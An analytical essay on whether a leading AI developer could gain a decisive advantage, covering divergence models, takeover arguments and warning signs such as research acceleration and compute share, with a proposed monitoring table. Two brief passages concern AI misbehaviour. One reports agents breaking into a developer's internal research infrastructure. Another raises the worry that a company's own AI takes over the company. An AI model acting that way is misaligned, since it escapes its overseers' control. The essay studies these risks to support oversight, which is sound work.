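Sytsma writes the decay rates as λ with the opposite sign. The leader gets a head start of three to 24 months, and once that has faded the gaps follow three equations:

Yearly change in x = βz − ax

Yearly change in z = ρx − bz − τ(z − h)

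Yearly change in h = μy − ch

The term with τ applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. In that case h also replaces z in the first equation, because a bloc can't learn from AI that it lacks the chips to run.

### The condition for divergence

When hardware is plentiful, only the first two equations matter and the τ term disappears. The technology gap then grows if βz is greater than ax, which means that z/x is greater than a/β. The deployment gap grows if ρx is greater than bz, which means that z/x is less than ρ/b. Both can grow at once only if a/β is less than ρ/b, so the condition for divergence is:

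βρ > ab

The left side is learning multiplied by pull, and the right side is the product of the two decay rates. If the condition holds, both gaps keep growing and the ratio between them settles. If it fails and both decay rates are positive, the gaps eventually shrink to zero.

Sytsma calls one example the development flywheel. Learning and pull are both 0.9, and both decay rates are 0.2:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

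When the two gaps are equal, each grows at a rate of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 a year, so it doubles in about a year. If the leader's technology starts 10% better and hardware stays plentiful, it will be about 23 times better after five years.

In the scaling wall, another of Sytsma's examples, learning is 0.05, pull is 0.1 and both decay rates are 0.25:

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is less than 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

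Here the gaps end up halving about every four years. The decay rates in the two examples are almost the same, so followers copy the leader at nearly the same speed in both. Measuring only that speed would not show which case applies.

When hardware is scarce, the leader has to buy more chips before it can deploy more AI. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + h, and the equation for hardware becomes:

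Yearly change in h = μ(x + h) − ch = μx − (c − μ)h

This has the same form as the equation for deployment, with μ in place of ρ and c − μ in place of b. The condition for divergence is therefore:

βμ > a(c − μ)

In the flywheel example, μ is 0.1 and c is 0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but the gaps take about four and a half years to double instead of one. Scarce chips slow the leader down but also protect it, because the follower has less income to buy chips with.

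This result depends on very high investment. A μ of 0.1 means spending about 10% of national output on AI infrastructure every year, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilization. The lowest value, 0.003, reflects cloud spending in late 2025. If the flywheel's other numbers stay the same, the lead grows only when μ is above about 0.036, 12 times the lowest value. Cloud companies' capital spending has since risen to nearly $700 billion a year, which is still less than 1% of world output.

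### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain parameter at random from its range. The runs covered four lengths of head start, with investment that responded either quickly or slowly. Depending on the combination, 20–24% of runs converged. In 2,024 runs, or about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in 20 years.

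The remaining runs (about 28%) diverged too slowly to reach that threshold, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A lead can therefore grow without becoming decisive in any period that matters to a company or government.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but did not make convergence rarer. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, while the share that converged stayed at about a fifth.

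Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-improving technology, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research so much that a technology gap widens by itself. This makes the decay rate in the equations negative. The product ab is then negative too, so the condition for divergence holds however weak learning and pull are, and every run with self-improving technology must diverge.

Sytsma drew the self-improvement parameter (−a) evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Since 0.50 of that 0.80 range is above zero, about 62.5% of the runs, or 2,500, had self-improving technology by assumption. Splitting the results this way gives a very different picture from the overall total:

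| | Self-improving technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Converged | None | 844 (56%) |
| Reached a hundredfold gap | 1,942 (78%) | 82 (5%) |

The frequencies are not probabilities, because nothing shows that every value in the range is equally likely. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of self-improving technology could reweight the results and get about a 13% chance of a hundredfold gap, while someone who thinks the chance is 90% would get about 70%. Both figures still depend on the ranges for the other parameters, and no historical data supports some of those ranges, including the ones for learning and pull.

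The upper limit of 0.50 is also weakly supported. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms, then supposes that automated research makes it improve four times as fast. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

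If only a tenth survived, the result would be 0.21. The calculation also gives the gap's yearly increase as an amount, but the model treats that number as the gap's percentage growth rate. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

The 82 runs without self-improvement are the more surprising result. In 80 of them, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, deployed more AI and learned from it. Only two relied on the flywheel with plentiful hardware, partly because chips usually run short as deployment grows. In a newsletter post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the typical run took about 14.5 years to reach a hundredfold gap without self-improvement and about ten years with it. The model therefore supports the claim that reinvestment alone can make a lead decisive, but only slowly and under unusual conditions.

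The equations also leave out some forces that would limit a lead. The parameters never change, so followers don't copy faster when there is more to copy. If they did, Sytsma notes, some leads that grow forever in the model would level off, though possibly at a very large gap. The model has no alliances or third parties, and it assumes AI does what its operators want.

### Applying the model to companies

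Sytsma's blocs are whole economies, and AI developers differ from them in ways that mostly weaken the feedback. A bloc in the model buys hardware with its own income, but a trailing company can spend investors' money. OpenAI, for example, has kept buying compute despite large operating losses. Companies can also rent chips from one another, so a hardware gap that would take a country years to close can shrink as soon as a contract starts. Anthropic's gap shrank this way when it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX.

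Investors can also strengthen the feedback. If they decide that only the leader will survive, they may stop funding the other developers, whose access to chips will then fall faster than their revenue.

Income gaps also matter less between companies than between countries. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was roughly 38 times that of the average leading Chinese firm, yet Moonshot's best model was only about three months behind. A country with a 38th of its rival's income would be in a much weaker position. The model's comparison between feedback and decay is useful for judging developers, but its hundredfold threshold and simulated frequencies are not.

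### Kokotajlo's argument

In Bostrom's account, a lead of a few months hardly matters if AI takes many years to go far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He assumed for the sake of argument that the transition would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects sharing in the progress. Even then, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

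Kokotajlo argues from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress were ten times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

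The leader could extend its lead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because it could use everything that others published as well as the discoveries it kept secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because leaks and spying depend on people. The Soviet Union, for example, had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb.

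The historical claim is plausible for battles between fleets or air forces but weaker for control of a country. American forces in Afghanistan had far newer weapons than the Taliban and still failed to keep them from power.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself, which he describes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*: he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Say a leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. Published research then speeds up, and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year. Even if the leader's secret stock grows to 150 ideas, its lead falls to about eight weeks. It would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

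This correction greatly weakens the argument if most progress is public, but it matters less if one developer does much of the research and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo still thinks a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Frontier developers already keep much of their best work secret, so his argument is more relevant to them than to the industrial powers of the 19th century.

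### How fast can followers copy?

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) treats copying as the most convincing reason to expect a lead to erode. A follower can buy a product and take it apart, or train its own model on a leader's outputs. Even an announcement can help. OpenAI gave competitors a strong hint about what to build when it showed in 2024 that its o1 model did better with more time to think.

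In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo replied that people would still need months to work out how a product was made. If the leader's AI were doing research at 100 times human speed, the copy would be obsolete before it was finished. Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed in large part because they pictured different followers. Kokotajlo pictured rivals with no AI comparable to the leader's, and he accepted that copying could be almost 100 times faster if they had it. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead might be too large to overcome if AI were improving extremely fast. The present situation is closer to Davidson's picture, because anyone can download the best open-weight model, which is about three months behind.

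Theft is a more direct way to catch up. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI laboratories have told him the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated the laboratories already. If they are right, followers may already have some of the leaders' secrets, which makes it harder to believe that a company could hide a breakthrough for a year or more.

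Employees who change jobs also carry secrets to rivals. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI did the research, since few or no people would know the details. A leader's secrets would then be safer than they are now, provided the AI itself was secure.

### Money, coalitions and governments

A developer that keeps its best models to itself gives up revenue, and competitors that sell theirs can use the income to buy more chips. Kokotajlo expected that a leading project could live on investors' money for around five years, as DeepMind had done. That looks too long at today's costs. Anthropic had about $249 billion after its stock offering and was spending about $40 billion a year on compute. If it stopped selling and its compute spending kept quadrupling every year, the money would last about 20 months, even with no other costs. That might be long enough to matter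 if progress were very fast. A developer could also give up much less revenue by selling an older model and using the newest one only for its own research.

Followers could also join forces. Forethought explains the importance of this with a model in which larger economies grow faster:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If k is 0.01, economies that start at 2 and 1 reach 10 and about 1.7 after 40 years, so the larger economy goes from twice the smaller one's size to six times. But countries that trade grow more like a single economy. A leader with 25% of world output would lose ground to the rest of the world if the other countries traded freely among themselves, so it would need more than half of world output to outgrow them.

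Kokotajlo doubts that rival AI projects could cooperate so well, because AI research, more than trade, depends on a few talented people working closely together. He adds that a successful coalition would effectively be another project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage. But developers already rent chips to competitors, and Google or SpaceX could offer a weaker competitor better terms if Anthropic pulled too far ahead.

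Governments have stronger tools. Sytsma simulated what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times richer. One policy slowed the leader's research and its access to hardware. Its strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving technology but only 12% of those with it. Limiting the leader's access to foreign markets prevented that gap in only 19% and 1% of runs, respectively. Acting earlier generally helped.

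A trailing company like Moonshot can't impose such controls on Anthropic's supply of chips, but the US government is limiting Moonshot's. Government action could therefore widen a lead as easily as close it. Kokotajlo worries mainly that a company would take control of a government rather than fight one, and that it would do so through lobbying and political campaigns that use AI, possibly after its own AI had taken over the company.

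Davidson thinks it is plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would pass that in nine months, since 2^9 is 512. Davidson originally estimated that capital would double about once a year after AI could do all human work. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything, and would have to keep its monopoly and avoid government intervention throughout. He now thinks faster doubling is more likely, because AI may first improve its own software enough to design much better factories and robots.

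## Warning signs of a decisive advantage

A warning is useful only if it comes while rivals or governments can still respond. If a developer's lead begins to reinforce itself, the effects should appear in roughly this order: its research speeds up, the models it uses in-house pull ahead of the ones it sells, and rivals' public models fall further behind. Customers and investors probably notice last. The developer may also gain a larger share of the world's research compute, or rivals may find it harder to learn what it knows, and either change could come even earlier.

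### How much researchers use AI

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Leading a task means doing most of it from high-level instructions while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was, on a scale Epoch AI proposed. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously but at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

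The share of work that Claude led rose from below 1% in February to 26%, but that jump probably exaggerates how much Claude improved. If Claude was already close to leading most of the tasks it collaborated on, a modest improvement would be enough for it to lead many of them. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude removed all human time from the 26% of work it led and gave no help with the rest, staff would get through only 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much work.

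OpenAI's figures measure spending and hours. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of agents at the prices customers pay. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that the heaviest users get through more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to $1.75 million, close to the annual pay of the top 1% of AI researchers in industry. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

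A developer's use of AI agents can rise while its research slows down. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into its internal research infrastructure, and the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks. The News International reports that agent use kept climbing anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures.

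One reason is that researchers do more than write code. If AI makes a fraction f of their work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would work only twice as fast.

Measures of what agents accomplish are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than its researchers had at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's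 *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Public code gives outsiders limited evidence of how much AI speeds up a developer's engineers. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool with public source code, and asked AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors made changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work on 8% of their days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less.

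### How much faster the research goes

METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

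The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Catching up may also explain part of the difference. Anthropic's best public model was almost five months behind OpenAI's at the start of 2026, and a developer has to improve faster than the frontier to catch up.

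METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, estimate from this that AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Giving AI 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale produces nearly the same number:

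2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli argues, the result is less than 1.4.

Even a speed-up of 1.7 surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. For now, most of the speed-up comes from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

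Analysts can't easily infer research speed from staff productivity, because the two differ so much. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If software supplies a share s of progress and compute keeps growing as before, doubling overall progress requires software to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast, which is three times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, making software improve x times as fast takes x² times as much labor, or about six to nine times in these cases. After allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and for easy discoveries running out, Cotra estimates roughly ten times as much labor.

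Others disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold labor speed-up would double progress, while Anthropic had suggested that doubling it would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it had then observed. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's estimate. But in May, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

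Public tests offer a partial check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) found that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lengthening time horizon may therefore overstate how close AI is to running a research program.

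Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research, so treating acceleration as a sign of self-improvement can raise a false alarm. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The likely causes of the acceleration were more reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer.

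A speed-up threatens a developer's rivals only if they don't get it too. If AI doubles everyone's pace, a three-month lead shrinks to six weeks, because the follower needs half the time to reach the leader's current position. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it can't be used to tell whether Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI or Google.

A doubled pace also does not prove that progress will keep accelerating by itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result rules out the extreme view that extra research labor is useless without extra compute. But compute could still become the limit later, and some new methods may work only at larger scales.

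### Models kept inside the company

A developer's in-house lead is the time between its best internal model reaching a given level of capability and customers being able to use a model that good. If this lead grows, the developer is gaining research help that nobody else can buy. The growth would be visible before public rankings changed, but only to the developer, outside evaluators with access, and perhaps a few early customers.

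Progress can accelerate without this being visible in public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public releases alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. Recent internal models don't fit that explanation, and including them raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the old rate to 1.9 times.

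The same release delay also matters more as progress speeds up. A model held back for three months can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the public model can if time horizons double every 3.6 months, and 3.2 times as long if they double every 1.8 months. Meanwhile, the leader's advantage may look smaller than it is, or even seem to shrink, because rivals are catching up with its old public model.

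Developers have innocent reasons for holding a model back, such as safety testing, a shortage of chips to serve it or a government order. The best way to recognize a false alarm is to check whether the developer's own researchers are using the model during the delay. A model that only testers are using does not help its owner's research.

### A lag that keeps widening

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a follower, and both double their time horizons every 3.6 months. The leader then speeds up to a doubling every 1.8 months, while the follower continues as before. The leader starts with an advantage of 3 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.83 doublings. After a year:

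Leader: 0.83 + 12 ÷ 1.8 = 7.5 doublings above the follower's starting point

Follower: 12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.33 doublings

Lag: (7.5 − 3.33) × 3.6 = 15 months

If the leader progresses r times as fast as the follower, the lag grows by r − 1 months every month. Here r is 2, so the follower falls another month behind each month.

However, the usual way of measuring a lag would miss most of this. Analysts look up when the leader first reached the follower's present level, which gives the right answer if both developers progress at the same steady pace. After the leader speeds up, that method looks backward to a time when the two were closer:

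| Months since the speed-up | Time the follower needs to catch up | Lag measured by looking up dates | Leader's time horizon ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 3 months | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3 months | 3.2 |
| 6 | 9 months | 4.5 months | 5.7 |
| 12 | 15 months | 7.5 months | 18 |

For the first three months after the leader speeds up, the measured lag doesn't change, because the follower is still reaching levels the leader passed before then, but the ratio of their time horizons changes immediately. Tracking the ratio and each developer's doubling time as well as the lag in months therefore gives earlier warning than tracking the lag alone.

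Anyone who can afford the testing can track this sign in released models. Its weakness is the assumption that the follower's pace stays the same. If the follower learned enough from the leader to double its time horizon every 2.4 months, the lag after a year would be six months instead of 15.

Lags also vary from one release to the next. If they came in random order, three successive lags would each be longer than the last one time in six, and four would one time in 24. The closest closed rival's lag matters most in judging a decisive advantage, and Google matched Claude Fable 5.1's score on Epoch AI's index within six weeks.

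### A growing share of research compute

The ideal measure would be a developer's share of the world's research compute. No world total is available, but the developer's share among the three leaders is a rough substitute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100 equivalents (34% of the three-company total), Anthropic about 710,000 (28%) and Google DeepMind perhaps a million (39%). All three figures depend on guesses about how the companies divide their chips.

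A lead in compute could appear a year or more before a lead in model capabilities, because developers sign contracts long before the chips arrive. Suppliers can see the orders, and satellite images can show the buildings, but only the developer knows how much of its compute goes to research.

A rise in a developer's research compute can be a false alarm if it comes from losing customers. A developer with a million H100e might use half of them for research. If it then lost enough business to free another 200,000 for research, its research compute would rise by 40% even though its position had weakened. Total compute and sales would show whether the developer was expanding or only reassigning chips its customers no longer used.

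### What rivals can still learn

Rivals learn from a leader's papers, former employees and released models. If less gets out, rivals copy more slowly and the lead lasts longer. Outsiders can count papers and follow well-known researchers, but even the victim may not notice a successful theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company soon trained an AI that replaces researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

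Treating a drop in published papers as a warning sign would cause constant false alarms, because frontier developers have been publishing less for years, for ordinary commercial reasons. Staff counts are also unreliable, because one person who understands a new training method may matter more than 50 who don't.

A better measure of secrecy is how long rivals take to reproduce a new method. DeepSeek's R1, for example, came out 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. If the next few important methods took rivals a year or more to reproduce, that would be much stronger evidence than a fall in publications. But the measure is slow, and it misses any method that rivals don't know exists.

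### Why money usually moves late

Suppose a developer's research speeds up in January. The first model to benefit is ready in May, reaches customers in July and brings in new sales over the summer. The company reports those sales in early November, ten months after the speed-up began. By then, in the example of the accelerating leader, the follower's lag would have grown from three months to 13.

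Market share can take even longer to change, because large customers need time to switch. If the leader keeps its best model for itself, its revenue and share might not rise at all. A valuation can change within minutes, but it reflects only what investors know.

Revenue might be an early warning sign if the lead grows mainly through reinvestment, with sales paying for the chips that widen the gap, as happened in nearly all of RAND's extreme cases without self-improving technology. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the revenue growth of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold a year in early 2026. Some of that acceleration arose only because Anthropic, which was growing much faster than OpenAI, became a larger part of the total.

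Sales of coding tools could also be an early sign, because the abilities customers pay for also speed up the developer's own research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use revenue as one way to estimate how much more capable AI must become to automate coding, although they prefer measures of how much AI speeds up engineers.

A stock market listing can make a company's valuation more up to date, because the company has to describe its prospects. Cotra reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company's safety policy defines this as progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause.

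### What developers could disclose

Anthropic published its 26% figure as part of a proposal linked to its chief executive's call for pacing frontier AI development. Under the proposal, developers would report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Larsen and Dean's proposal for pacing AI would add an outside audit of compute records.

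OpenAI has begun publishing similar figures. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers agent use relative to the cost of human labor, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run, and scores on the company's own version of the ECI. The index scores are the most useful for detecting faster progress, since the other figures mostly measure activity.

These disclosures would still miss important signs. A fuller set would include:

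- the date on which staff began using each major model, alongside its release date
- each internal model's score on a test that all developers share
- total compute and the share used for research, every quarter
- the number of research staff who left for rivals
- any known theft of models or training methods

A shared test matters because Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own version of the capabilities index. Readers can follow each company's progress over time but can't reliably compare the two.

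Secrecy is the most serious objection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern about explaining why research sped up, which could help rivals do the same, but a weaker reason to hide the pace of research, which reveals much less about how to match it.

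As a compromise, METR's staff saw the private data, published their main conclusions and described which important evidence they had to leave out. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence could support several readings. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

Outside access has already revealed details missing from a company's public report. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version described a higher figure as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed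 the company's early-warning threshold. When a company is close to a threshold, reporting only whether it has passed it can mislead readers.

Cost is a smaller problem. METR's investigation took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at four developers would take about ten full-time people, or $5 million a year at $500,000 each. Anthropic spends that much on compute in just over an hour. The developers' own staff would also have to spend time on it.

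The work needed for testing could grow much faster. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of work. If time horizons grow tenfold in a year and the tasks have to lengthen at the same rate, the same exercise would require 32,000 hours the next year. Evaluators may have to use fewer long tasks or rely more on records of real research.

### A monitoring table

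The thresholds below are judgements, since there are too few past cases to test them. Crossing one is a reason to investigate, and crossing two would be a reason for governments and rivals to act, especially if either is research pace or capability lag. Research pace matters because a leader that progresses 1.5 times as fast as its rival adds six months to its lead every year.

| Sign | Reading in late 2026 | Threshold (judgement) |
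|---|---|---|
| Pace of research, leader compared with nearest rival | Anthropic is at about twice its own earlier pace; no comparable figure for rivals | 1.5 times the rival's pace for six months |
| Time between in-house use of a model and its release | Mostly unpublished | More than six months, or longer at each of four major releases |
| Capability lag of the nearest closed rival | Six weeks or less | More than six months, or longer at each of four major releases |
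| Largest share of the three leaders' research compute | About 39%, very uncertain | More than half for a year |
| Time rivals take to reproduce a major new method | About four months for reasoning models in 2024–25 | More than a year for two methods in a row |
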